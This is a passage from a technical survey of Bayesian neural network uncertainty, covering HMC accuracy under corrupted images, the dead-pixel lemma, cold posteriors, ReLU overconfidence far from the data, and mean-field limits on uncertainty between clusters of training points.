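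Agreement between chains does not prove that they represent the posterior correctly, because they could all spend too long in small regions of weight space and too little time in large ones. Later work also found convergence hard to establish. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) argues that classical diagnostics are not useful for these networks, partly because many different weight settings give the same function, and that averaging over all weights can hide a layer that has not converged. It also reports a well-calibrated model whose chains differed substantially in their predictions. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) found reasonably good mixing in the outputs and generally weaker mixing in the weights. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026), one family of samplers stayed close to whichever MAP solution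 it started from on a medium-sized network. Another family reached the same test error from every start, but mixed too slowly to support a claim of full convergence.

These doubts affect how precisely we can state the posterior's accuracy on corrupted images. They matter less for explaining the failure, because a short proof gives the exact posterior of the weights involved without sampling.

### Accuracy on clean and corrupted images

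CIFAR-10-C is a set of CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur and other corruptions at five strengths. On clean images, the sampled ResNet-20 was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution. On images with the strongest pixelation, where people can still recognise the objects, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for MAP.

Izmailov and colleagues then tested smaller networks, for which a chain of 100 samples took between one and a half and three hours on eight accelerators. They compared HMC with a MAP solution and an ensemble of ten MAP solutions. These networks used ReLUs, whose kinks make HMC's steps less accurate. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) argues that HMC is poorly suited to such networks. The inefficiency increases the computation needed, but the accept-or-reject rule still corrects for inaccurate steps. As a check,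 Izmailov and colleagues extended one MNIST run to 1,200 samples. Accuracy under impulse noise rose only from 90.7% to 91.3%, and the largest change was from 34.8% to 38.0%, under an added stripe.

The table gives accuracy for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
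| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Change of scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The variational approximation, which takes less compute, matched or beat the close approximation under every corruption, sometimes by a wide margin. The differences were even larger with a small convolutional network. Under the brightness and fog corruptions, HMC with a Laplace prior was no more accurate than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90%. HMC was most competitive on clean images and on sheared, scaled, rotated or shifted digits.

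Natural changes of dataset also caused problems for HMC. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the convolutional network trained on MNIST scored nearly 20 points lower with HMC than with MAP. The fully connected network did about equally badly with every method. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on STL-10, another set of natural images, HMC did better than MAP but much worse than the ensemble.

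### Calibration and likelihood

All of these figures are accuracies, and a network whose accuracy falls to 44% is still calibrated if its confidence falls to match. For example, if a MAP network were right 69% of the time with mean confidence of 85%, the gap would be 16 percentage points. If a sampled network were right 44% of the time with mean confidence of 55%, the gap would be 11 points, so its overall confidence would be closer to its accuracy even though it is much less accurate.

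For the small network on CIFAR-10-C, Izmailov and colleagues report that HMC had, on average, a better ECE and log-likelihood (the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) than MAP. At high levels of corruption, HMC was much worse than the ensemble on both measures. Under the strongest impulse noise and pixelation, it was also worse than MAP on both, so falling confidence did not make up for falling accuracy. For ResNet-20, the ECE results under corruption were mixed, and HMC's average log-likelihood at the highest strength was slightly worse than MAP's.

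Another experiment shows that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee higher likelihood. Izmailov and colleagues altered the MNIST training images so that ten pixels revealed the label, then removed this information at test time. With the fully connected network, HMC was more accurate than MAP (90.8% against 88.7%) but had a worse log-likelihood ($-0.598$ against $-0.527$). The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the correct labels was 0.55, compared with 0.59 for MAP. With the convolutional network, HMC did better than MAP on both measures (64.3% and $-1.33$ against 48.6% and $-2.21$), though the ensemble did better still.

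Izmailov and colleagues reject the possible defence that users should want low confidence on corrupted images. In their view, a good account of uncertainty should not amount to near-total ignorance about an image that is only slightly unusual and still easy to recognise. In a system that defers to an expert, such a network would send the expert many images that an ordinary network could have labelled correctly.

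### Weights attached to dead pixels

MNIST digits have black corners, so some pixels are zero in every training image. Let $x^i$ be such a dead pixel, let $w$ be the weight that connects it to one hidden unit, and let $W_-$ stand for all the other weights. The pixel adds $x^iw=0$ to the unit's input on every training image. The likelihood therefore does not depend on $w$, which means that $p(D\mid w,W_-)=p(D\mid W_-)$. If the prior makes $w$ independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

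$$p(w,W_-\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid W_-)\,p(W_-)}{p(D)}\;p(w)=p(W_-\mid D)\,p(w).$$

The dead-pixel lemma of Izmailov and colleagues shows that the posterior of $w$, the dead pixel's weight, is exactly its prior, whatever the size of the training set. A posterior draw therefore gives the pixel a random weight from the prior, while MAP sets $w$ to the value that maximises $p(w)$, which is zero for the usual normal prior.

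The two-weight linear model in the previous section had the same structure, but there the random weight averaged to zero, so it widened the error bar and left the mean prediction alone. A ReLU prevents this cancellation. Suppose a hidden unit receives a total of 1 from the ordinary pixels, and a corruption adds noise of standard deviation 3 to 100 dead pixels. With a prior variance of 1/100 for each weight, as in the MNIST experiments, the dead pixels contribute a random term with variance $100\times9/100=9$ across posterior draws. If $Z$ is standard normal, the unit's average output becomes

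$$E\max(0,\,1+3Z)=\Phi(\tfrac13)+3\varphi(\tfrac13)\approx1.76,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Under MAP the output would still be 1. In about 37% of the draws the unit is switched off completely, and later layers lose the feature it had learned.

### Any linear dependence among the inputs

Dead pixels are easy to find and remove, but the same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear equation. Suppose two pixels are always equal in the training images, and the data require their weights to sum to 2. The MAP weights are $(1,1)$, while posterior draws might be $(3,-1)$ or $(-2,4)$. All three settings give the same output on every training image. If noise changes the two pixels from $(1,1)$ to $(1.5,\,0.5)$, the MAP output stays at 2, but the other two settings give 4 and $-1$.

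In general, suppose that all training inputs satisfy $\sum_j c_jx^j=c_0$, with the constants scaled so that their squares sum to 1, and that the first-layer weights and biases have independent normal priors with variance $\alpha^2$. For a hidden unit with weights $w_j$ and bias $b$, the combination

$$\sum_j c_jw_j-c_0b$$

keeps its prior distribution $N(0,\alpha^2)$ in the posterior, and MAP sets it to zero. The proof treats the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, then rotates the axes so that one axis points along the constants $(c,-c_0)$. Rotation leaves independent normal priors with equal variances unchanged. In the new coordinates, one input is zero for all training data, so the lemma applies.

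A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere in the image, so a dead corner pixel has no weight of its own. The result still holds when every filter-sized patch of every training image, including patches that overlap the border, satisfies the same linear equation.

Real images mostly have near-dependences, with very little variation in some directions. A linear model shows how much difference a little variation makes. If the inputs have variance $\lambda$ along some direction, separate from the others, and the noise variance is 1, then the posterior variance of the corresponding weight is

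$$\Big(\frac1{\alpha^2}+n\lambda\Big)^{-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2=0.01$ and $n=60{,}000$, the posterior keeps less than 0.2% of the prior variance for $\lambda=1$, about 62% for $\lambda=0.001$, and 99.9% for $\lambda=10^{-6}$. More data would eventually constrain all three weights, but constraining the last would take hundreds of millions of images.

Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring first-layer weights along the principal components of the training data, which are uncorrelated directions ranked by how much the images vary along them. Along the low-variance components, the weights in HMC samples almost exactly followed the prior, while MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 lowest-variance components damaged HMC's accuracy but hardly affected MAP's, while noise along the 50 highest-variance components affected both similarly. This helps explain why some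 corruptions are worse than others. Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction, including the low-variance ones, but shifting a digit leaves the statistics of its small patches nearly unchanged, so a convolutional network still performs well.

### Why MAP networks and ensembles escape

In ordinary training, the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero any combination of weights that the training data don't constrain. Without the penalty, these combinations have zero gradient and stay at their random starting values. Izmailov and colleagues found that training without a penalty was still competitive, because common starting values are small. When they used larger starting values, the networks became less robust to most corruptions.

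A deep ensemble consists of such networks, so its members all have these small weights and are insensitive to directions in which the training data did not vary. That helps when the new variation is noise, but if the new variation affects the correct answer, this part of the network adds no uncertainty to the prediction. The success of ensembles on corrupted images is therefore little evidence for the exact posterior.

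Mean-field variational inference partly avoids this problem because it cannot represent the posterior correctly. With two equal pixels, the exact posterior is narrow for $w_1+w_2$ and wide for $w_1-w_2$. Mean-field inference treats the two weights as independent, which gives their sum and difference the same variance, so an approximation that fits the data's constraint on the sum also makes the difference narrow. A dead pixel has its own weight, for which the approximation can match the prior exactly. This partial protection is consistent with the method's accuracy under Gaussian noise, which is between those of HMC and MAP.

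### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really*, had already cast doubt on Bayesian posteriors in deep learning. They studied cold posteriors, which sharpen the ordinary posterior with a temperature $T$ below 1:

$$p_T(W\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid W)\,p(W)\big)^{1/T}.$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the distribution collapses onto the MAP solution. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found little need for cooling on clean data and attributed most of the reported benefit to data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images. They conjectured that cooling might still help under shift.

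The dead-pixel lemma implies that cooling should help somewhat. At $T=0.01$, the prior variance of an unconstrained weight falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, so the standard deviation of the random term in the earlier example falls from 3 to 0.3. Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling improved accuracy under some noise corruptions, but it hurt under the brightness and stripe corruptions and brought no significant average improvement on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it substantially reduced performance on clean images.

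Cooling to $T=0.01$ also makes 60,000 images count as 6 million, so the posterior's spread no longer represents what the data and the original prior imply. Castillo and Egels's theorem does not cover cold posteriors, because their fractional posteriors raise the likelihood to a power below 1 and cooling raises it to a power above 1.

### Priors shaped by the training inputs

Laplace and other heavy-tailed priors did not solve the problem on MNIST. Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a first-layer prior, called EmpCov, that uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training inputs:

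$$w\sim N(0,\ a\Sigma+\epsilon I).$$

Here $a$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The prior variance along a principal component with variance $\lambda$ is $a\lambda+\epsilon$, so a direction with no variation in the training data gets prior variance $\epsilon$. The lemma still applies to that direction and the data still do not constrain it, but the prior is now so narrow that new variation there has little effect.

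On the small convolutional network trained on MNIST, EmpCov raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10-C, EmpCov was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched the ensemble in both ECE and log-likelihood. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) found that EmpCov made ensembles only slightly more robust. This supports the explanation, since one would expect little improvement if MAP training already suppresses those directions.

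HMC was still less accurate than MAP on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and EmpCov barely helped the convolutional network on MNIST under brightness or fog. Both of these MNIST corruptions raise the average pixel value, and adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights. If that product is strongly negative, the next ReLU sets the feature to zero everywhere. A second prior, which pulls the sum of each filter's weights towards zero, greatly improved accuracy under both corruptions but not under Gaussian noise. EmpCov also failed to help when ten pixels revealed the training labels. Those pixels varied strongly in training, so the prior allowed them large weights, and the fully connected network's log-likelihood fell from $-0.598$ to $-1.146$.

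EmpCov is based on the assumption that directions with little variation are unimportant. Wang and Aitchison point out that an older proposal, Zellner's g-prior, instead gives larger weights to low-variance directions. They suspect that EmpCov suits images, and that the g-prior suits problems whose informative inputs have very different scales. Choosing between the two priors requires knowledge of the application.

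Wang and Aitchison corrected the test inputs rather than the posterior. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of test images and transforms the features at each layer so that their means and spatial covariances match those from training. The transformation leaves the training data unchanged, so the posterior does not change and the published HMC samples remain valid. At the highest corruption level on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose by 24.6 points for HMC and 12.4 points for ensembles. A simpler correction based on batch normalisation, which adjusts features using the current batch's statistics, gave gains of 21.9 and 10.6 points.

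The larger gains for HMC fit the idea that its random weights were reacting to unfamiliar variation. But ShiftMatch needs a batch of images with the same corruption, which the methods it outperformed did not use. It also treats any change in the features' statistics as a nuisance. If a new camera site has more trucks and fewer birds, the statistics should change, and forcing them back to their training values could remove useful information.

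### Concentration in functions without concentration in weights

Izmailov and colleagues diagnose a lack of posterior concentration. They contrast this with failures in which the model contains no good function and the posterior concentrates on a bad one. Their model did contain a reasonable solution, since MAP estimation had found one.

The diagnosis is compatible with the concentration theorems, which measure distance between functions on the training points or the training distribution. Changing a dead-pixel weight does not change the function there, so the posterior over functions can concentrate fully in the theorems' sense while the posterior for that weight stays as wide as its prior. Images with noise in the dead pixels lie outside the support of the training distribution, where, as the previous section explained, the predictions depend mainly on the prior.

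Kong and Kim's theorem illustrates the point especially well because it covers fully connected networks with independent normal priors, as in the MNIST experiments, though its networks grow with the sample size. Castillo and Egels's heavy-tailed prior would probably behave differently, because its scale factor is so small that nearly all dead-pixel weights would be negligible and noise in those pixels would do little harm. But this protection would come from the prior's scale, and their theorem would hold on the training distribution even without the protection.

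Very small training sets produce the same failure without any shift. With 50 MNIST images, the training data vary in at most 50 of the 784 input directions, and ordinary test digits vary in many of the others. Izmailov and colleagues measured 53.4% accuracy for HMC and 66.4% for MAP at this size. With 100 images, accuracy was 65.4% for HMC and 74.3% for MAP, and with 1,000 images both reached about 90%. More training images cover more of the directions in which test digits vary, but they add no information about the weights on pixels that are black in every digit.

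## ReLU classifiers on inputs scaled far from the data

On corrupted images, the sampled posterior did badly because some weights stayed too uncertain. Inputs scaled far beyond the training data cause the opposite problem, because the classifier becomes more confident on them as the data determine the weights more precisely, whether or not its predictions are right.

### Why scaling drives confidence to 1

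Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes almost fully confident on nearly any input when that input is multiplied by a large enough number. The proof relies on the network being piecewise affine. Each hidden unit is either on or off at a given input, and as long as no unit switches, the network computes an affine function $Vx+a$. The input space therefore splits into finitely many convex regions, meaning that each region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

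Now follow the ray $\delta x$ as the scale $\delta$ grows. If the ray left a region and later came back, convexity would put the stretch in between inside the region as well, which is a contradiction. The ray therefore visits each region at most once, and since there are finitely many regions, it must stay in the last one forever. In that region, the score of class $k$ is $\delta\,v_k\cdot x+a_k$. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the class $k^*$ with the steepest score the probability

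$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne k^*}\exp\big(-\delta\,(v_{k^*}-v_l)\cdot x+a_l-a_{k^*}\big)} .$$

Every exponent tends to minus infinity, so the probability tends to 1. The argument works only if a single class has the steepest slope, which is true in almost every direction unless two classes have identical slopes. If two scores are equal at $\delta=0$ and their difference grows by 2 per unit of scale, confidence is 0.88 at $\delta=1$ and 0.99995 at $\delta=5$. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that divides all scores by a constant, only delays the approach to 1.

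Networks can become highly confident at short distances from the data. Hein and colleagues scaled images of random noise until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. The theorem does not apply directly to images because real pixels have a maximum value. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise to the valid range, the networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. Training the networks to be unsure about noise raised the median factor to about $3\times10^{15}$ on MNIST but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

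Averaging several networks changes the limit, but confidence still approaches a fixed value. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) considers scaling a single input feature, as might happen if a hospital recorded a laboratory value in the wrong unit. It proves, under mild conditions, that the uncertainty of ReLU classifiers approaches a constant, and extends the result to ensembles and variational methods. In an ensemble of ten networks, for example, each member eventually assigns almost all its probability to one class. If nine of them predict the same class, the ensemble's confidence in that class approaches 0.9 as the feature is scaled further.

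### A normal distribution on the last layer

A posterior over weights works like a very large ensemble. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) derives the confidence of binary classifiers with such a posterior on inputs far from the data. In the simplest version, the lower layers are fixed and supply features $\phi(x)$, and only the last-layer weights have a distribution, $N(\mu,\Sigma)$. This distribution usually comes from the Laplace approximation, which centres a normal distribution on the MAP solution and sets its covariance from the curvature of the log-posterior there.

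Far along a ray, the features are affine in the scale, $\phi(\delta x)=\delta u+c$. For large $\delta$, the score of class 1 is then roughly normal with mean $\delta m$ and standard deviation $\delta s$, where

$$m=\mu\cdot u,\qquad s^2=u^{\top}\Sigma\,u .$$

The predicted probability is the average of the logistic function $S(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ over this distribution. The average has no exact formula, but $S(z)$ is close to the normal distribution function $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,z)$, which is easy to average. This probit approximation gives

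$$P(\text{class }1)\approx S\!\left(\frac{\delta m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\delta^2s^2}}\right)\;\longrightarrow\; S\!\left(\frac{m}{s\sqrt{\pi/8}}\right).$$

The mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to $\delta$, so their ratio approaches a constant and confidence approaches a limit below 1. With $m=2$ and $s=0.5$, the approximate limit is $S(6.38)$, or about 0.998. The true limit is higher, at $\Phi(m/s)=\Phi(4)=0.99997$. This is the share of weight draws with a positive slope, which the average approaches because, far from the data, each draw assigns one class a probability near 1.

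Kristiadi and colleagues got much lower values in their experiments. They trained networks on pairs of easily confused classes and tested them on noise images scaled by 100. MAP confidence was at least 98.8% in every case, compared with 50.6% for CIFAR-10, 51.2% for SVHN and 67.5% for MNIST with the last-layer method. These low values are partly due to tuning, since they chose the prior variance to keep confidence low on noise images and high on ordinary ones. Mean confidence on ordinary MNIST test digits fell from 99.9% to 79.4%, although the method leaves the decision boundary, and so the accuracy, unchanged. If the network classifies nearly all of those digits correctly, as MNIST networks usually do, the method makes it underconfident by about 20 percentage points.

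The theory covers only two classes, and results with ten classes were uneven. On noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered confidence to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.9% for MNIST. A Laplace approximation over all layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

### More data bring the overconfidence back

The limit depends on $m/s$, and concentration makes $s$ small. What follows is an inference from Kristiadi and colleagues' formulas, not a result they state. With prior variance $\tau^2$, the Laplace covariance is

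$$\Sigma=\Big(\frac{1}{\tau^2}I+H\Big)^{-1},\qquad H=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class 1 at training point $i$. Every training point adds a term to $H$. If the features vary in all directions and the labels are noisy, $s$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ while $m$ settles at a fixed value. The table assumes $m=2$ and $s=20/\sqrt n$.

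| Training points | $s$ | Limit from the probit approximation | Share of draws with positive slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.99997 |
| 160,000 | 0.05 | $1-2\times10^{-28}$ | even closer to 1 |

In the last row, the Bayesian classifier is practically as confident as the MAP solution. All the added data could come from the original training region, in which case the classifier would have become certain about distant inputs without being trained on any of them.

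This still happens when the features separate the labels perfectly. Then $p_i(1-p_i)$ shrinks as the fit improves, so $s$ falls more slowly, but $m$ keeps growing. With a single feature equal to $\pm1$ and a standard normal prior, going from 100 to 10,000 points lowers $s$ only from 0.49 to 0.35 but raises $m$ from 3.4 to 7.2, so the ratio $m/s$ triples.

### Fixed features and identifiable weights

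This inference rests on two assumptions, one of which is that the features are fixed. Two settings of the last-layer weights that agree near the data can then disagree far away only through features that the data barely activate. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists fixed features as a limitation of last-layer methods, because these methods ignore uncertainty about the features. A posterior over all layers includes networks with different kinks beyond the data, and the concentration theorems do not guarantee that those networks agree there.

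The other assumption is that the data identify the weights. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the features are $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,x-5)$. The second feature is zero on every training input, so its weight keeps its prior distribution. If the data fix the first weight at 2 and the second has a standard normal prior, the slope beyond $x=5$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for any sample size, so the probit limit stays at 0.96.

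In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) builds an approximate posterior that gives zero variance to weight changes that, to first order, alter the network's outputs on the training data, and unit variance to those that do not. This is in a sense the endpoint of concentration, where only the prior's uncertainty remains.

Some free directions have no effect on predictions anywhere, though, so uncertainty along them should not lower confidence far from the data. One is the ReLU rescaling symmetry in the earlier seven-weight network. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that this symmetry violates the assumptions of the classical large-sample theory for the Laplace approximation. The $1/\sqrt n$ calculation above is therefore reliable only for a last layer with identifiable weights.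 In a full network, confidence far from the data may stay below 1, but then the prior and the architecture determine by how much.

### Adding infinitely many features

To push far-away confidence all the way down, the standard deviation of the score has to grow faster than its mean. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, achieve this by adding a random function built from infinitely many ReLUs. In one dimension, they place kinks at every position $c>0$ and give each ReLU a small independent random weight. At a point $x$, only the ReLUs with kinks below $x$ are active, and the variance is

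$$\tau^2\int_0^x(x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{\tau^2x^3}{3},$$

where $\tau^2$ now sets the scale of the added function. With finitely many ReLUs, the variance grows like $x^2$ beyond the last kink. With infinitely many, new ones keep switching on and the growth is cubic. The standard deviation is then of order $\delta^{3/2}$ while the mean is of order $\delta$, so the score in the probit formula shrinks like $1/\sqrt\delta$. Kristiadi and colleagues prove, using the probit approximation and a linearised network, that confidence with $C$ classes tends to $1/C$.

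Convergence can be slow. If we add a variance of $0.01\,\delta^3$ to the concentrated classifier from the table, with $m=2$ and $s=0.05$, its confidence is still 0.9999 at $\delta=10$, then falls to 0.73 at $\delta=1{,}000$ and 0.53 at $\delta=100{,}000$. A larger added variance would speed up convergence but would also affect predictions closer to the data. A limit at infinity also does not constrain the uncertainty in a gap between two groups of training points.

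The extension works after training because the added function is almost zero near the origin, where Kristiadi and colleagues assume the data lie. They can therefore add its prior variance to an existing posterior without updating it. Posterior concentration barely reduces this added variance, because more data near the origin carry almost no information about the added function. *PRESCRIBE (2025)*, a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a different guarantee. It estimates the density of the training features and treats that density as evidence for a prediction. The features of a scaled input eventually move off in a straight line, by Hein and colleagues' ray argument, and under mild conditions the evidence tends to zero.

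Kristiadi and colleagues scaled noise images by a factor of 2,000 and averaged ten posterior draws. The extension lowered the confidence of an all-layer Laplace approximation from 64.5% to 29.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% on SVHN. Averaging only ten draws cannot bring confidence much closer to the theoretical 10%. If each draw picks one of ten classes at random, the most popular class receives 27.5% of the votes on average, the same as the SVHN result.

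Closer to the data, better detection of unfamiliar images did not bring better calibration. Kristiadi and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary test images and measured the share of images from unrelated datasets that also passed. Adding the extension, tuned on noise images, to the last-layer method cut that share from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST and from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10. It also raised the ECE on ordinary test images from 0.140 to 0.196 for MNIST and from 0.028 to 0.125 for CIFAR-10. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the last-layer method alone had cut the ECE from 0.226 to 0.080, and adding the tuned extension raised it to 0.095. Detection depends only on whether unfamiliar images get lower confidence than familiar ones, so it can improve while the probabilities become less well calibrated.

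### When uniform confidence is calibrated

Hein and colleagues call low confidence far from the data a minimal requirement for a classifier, because it could prompt a check by a doctor or by another sensor. That is a sensible reason, but whether low confidence is calibrated depends on the labels of the distant inputs. A uniform prediction over ten classes is calibrated there only if the predicted label is right 10% of the time.

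Kristiadi and colleagues also scaled real test images, whose labels presumably stay the same, since a 7 with all its pixels multiplied by 100 is still a 7. A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies $f(\delta x)=\delta f(x)$, so it also picks the same class at every scale. If it is right on 99% of the original digits, it is right on 99% of the scaled ones. A confidence of 100% would then be off by 1 percentage point and a confidence of 10% by 89. Networks with biases may change their answers as the scale grows, but Kristiadi and colleagues plot only confidence for these images, so we can't tell from their experiment which method is better calibrated. We can't tell from noise images either, because they have no correct label.

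*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) offers a related defense of confident extrapolation, arguing that a network should stay confident where a symmetry it has learned continues to hold. Forcing high uncertainty everywhere away from the training points, it argues, can make the network underconfident on valid inputs. However, its supporting scores were measured on inputs from the data distribution, so they do not show that such symmetries hold far from the data.

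When nothing is known about the labels of distant inputs, a uniform prediction is best seen as a hedge against large calibration error. Suppose a two-class classifier has confidence $p$ on a set of distant inputs, and its accuracy there could be anything from 0 to 1. Since $p$ is at least 0.5, the largest possible gap between confidence and accuracy is $p$. Choosing $p=0.5$ minimizes this worst-case gap, but the gap can still be as large as 0.5.

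## Uncertainty in a gap between two groups of training points

Suppose the training points of a one-dimensional regression problem form two clusters with a gap between them. Inputs in the gap are outside the training support, so the data alone do not determine the function there. Unlike the scaled inputs of the previous section, these inputs have training points on both sides. A user would want error bars that are narrow at the clusters and wider in the middle.

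In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) compared uncertainty in a gap between two clusters of training points with uncertainty at the clusters. They fitted a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to noisy samples of a sine wave. HMC gave wider error bars in the gap than at the clusters. Mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, gave error bars of similar width in both places. The variational concentration theorems described earlier do not rule out this result, because the distances they use ignore inputs that never occur in training.

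### Why independent weights fail

A network with three hidden units and fixed kinks shows the difficulty:

$$f(x)=w_1\max(0,x+1)+w_2\max(0,x)+w_3\max(0,x-1).$$

Suppose the function is zero at both training points, $-1$ and 1. The network's output is always zero at $-1$, $w_1$ at 0, and $2w_1+w_2$ at 1, so any draw with $w_2=-2w_1$ fits the data. If $w_1$ has standard deviation 1, the output also has standard deviation 1 at 0, but it does not vary at either training point. If the two weights keep their variances of 1 and 4 but become independent, the variance at 0 is still 1, but the variance at 1 rises from 0 to 8. A mean-field approximation can restore the fit only by shrinking both variances, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap.

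Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, turned this into a theorem about fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer and an independent normal distribution for every weight and bias. Take a point $r$ on the line segment between $p$ and $q$. If the segment passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than $p$ and $q$ are, then

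$$\mathrm{Var}f(r)\le \mathrm{Var}f(p)+\mathrm{Var}f(q).$$

The same bound holds if the segment crosses a plane $x_d=0$ at a right angle and $r$ is closer to that plane than both endpoints. With one input, both conditions mean that zero lies between $p$ and $q$ and $r$ is nearer to zero than either. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at $-1$ and at 1, it is at most 0.14 anywhere between. The theorem gives no bound between clusters at 2 and 4, but practitioners usually centre their inputs, which tends to put zero in the gap.

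A companion theorem covers Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units at prediction time and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty estimate. If dropout doesn't remove inputs, the variance of a one-hidden-layer network is a convex function of the input, so the variance in a gap can never exceed the larger of the variances at its two ends, wherever the clusters lie. If dropout also removes inputs, the result is weaker and covers only the origin, where the variance cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround it.

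The proof starts by fixing the first-layer weights. Each hidden unit then receives a total $a_i(x)$ that is affine in $x$, and because the output weights are independent,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid \text{first layer}\big)=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}(b).$$

Every squared term is convex, so the sum cannot be larger inside a segment than at both endpoints. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative, as in the example with $w_2=-2w_1$. This completes the proof for dropout, because dropout fixes the first layer. In a mean-field network the first layer is random too and contributes the variance of each unit's output. That variance need not be convex, but on one side of zero it grows with distance from zero and is at least as large as at the mirror-image point. Its value at $r$ therefore cannot exceed its value at the endpoint on that side.

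Both theorems depend only on the family of approximating distributions. A better optimiser or a different prior cannot help.

### What depth changes

With two or more hidden layers the restriction disappears. Foong, Burt and colleagues prove that for any continuous mean function $g$ and any continuous non-negative variance function $h$ on a bounded, closed region, some mean-field network comes as close as desired to both. A dropout network can do the same if it keeps all its inputs. The mean-field construction uses two units in the last hidden layer. One computes $g$, up to a constant, and has an output weight close to 1. The other computes $\sqrt h$ and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1, so a draw from the network is approximately

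$$f(x)=g(x)+z\sqrt{h(x)},\qquad z\sim N(0,1).$$

Every draw in this construction has the same shape in the gap, scaled by one random number. The exact posterior would contain many shapes, but the theorem concerns only the mean and variance at each input separately.

It also does not show that training finds such a network. To check, Foong, Burt and colleagues placed two clusters in a plane and compared each approximation's standard deviation with that of exact inference in an infinitely wide network, at 300 points along the line through the clusters. For one and two hidden layers, HMC agreed closely with the infinite-width reference. Mean-field inference and dropout often gave standard deviations that were too small by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, and increasing the depth to ten layers did not fix this. With a prior of smaller variance, both methods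 were less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data.

The training objective appears to be partly responsible for the low uncertainty in the gap. In another experiment, Foong, Burt and colleagues first fitted two-layer networks directly to a reference mean and variance with wide error bars in the gap. They then switched gradually to the standard variational objective, and the networks lost the extra uncertainty.

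*Liberty or Depth* (2020) draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar evidence. Its three-layer mean-field networks, with 100 units per layer, showed clearly more uncertainty in the gap than one-layer networks, though less than HMC. *Liberty or Depth* searched over temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to balance the prior against the data, while Foong, Burt and colleagues used no temperature, and this difference could matter.

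*Liberty or Depth* also objects that the one-layer bound can be extremely loose when there are many input dimensions. For a general point inside a ten-dimensional cube centred on the origin, applying the theorem repeatedly bounds the variance by the sum of the variances at all 1,024 corners. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at every corner, the bound allows a standard deviation of up to 3.2 inside the cube. However, Foong, Burt and colleagues also examined lines between random clusters in five dimensions and found the same lack of uncertainty, even though the theorem does not cover those lines.

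### Gaps in real data

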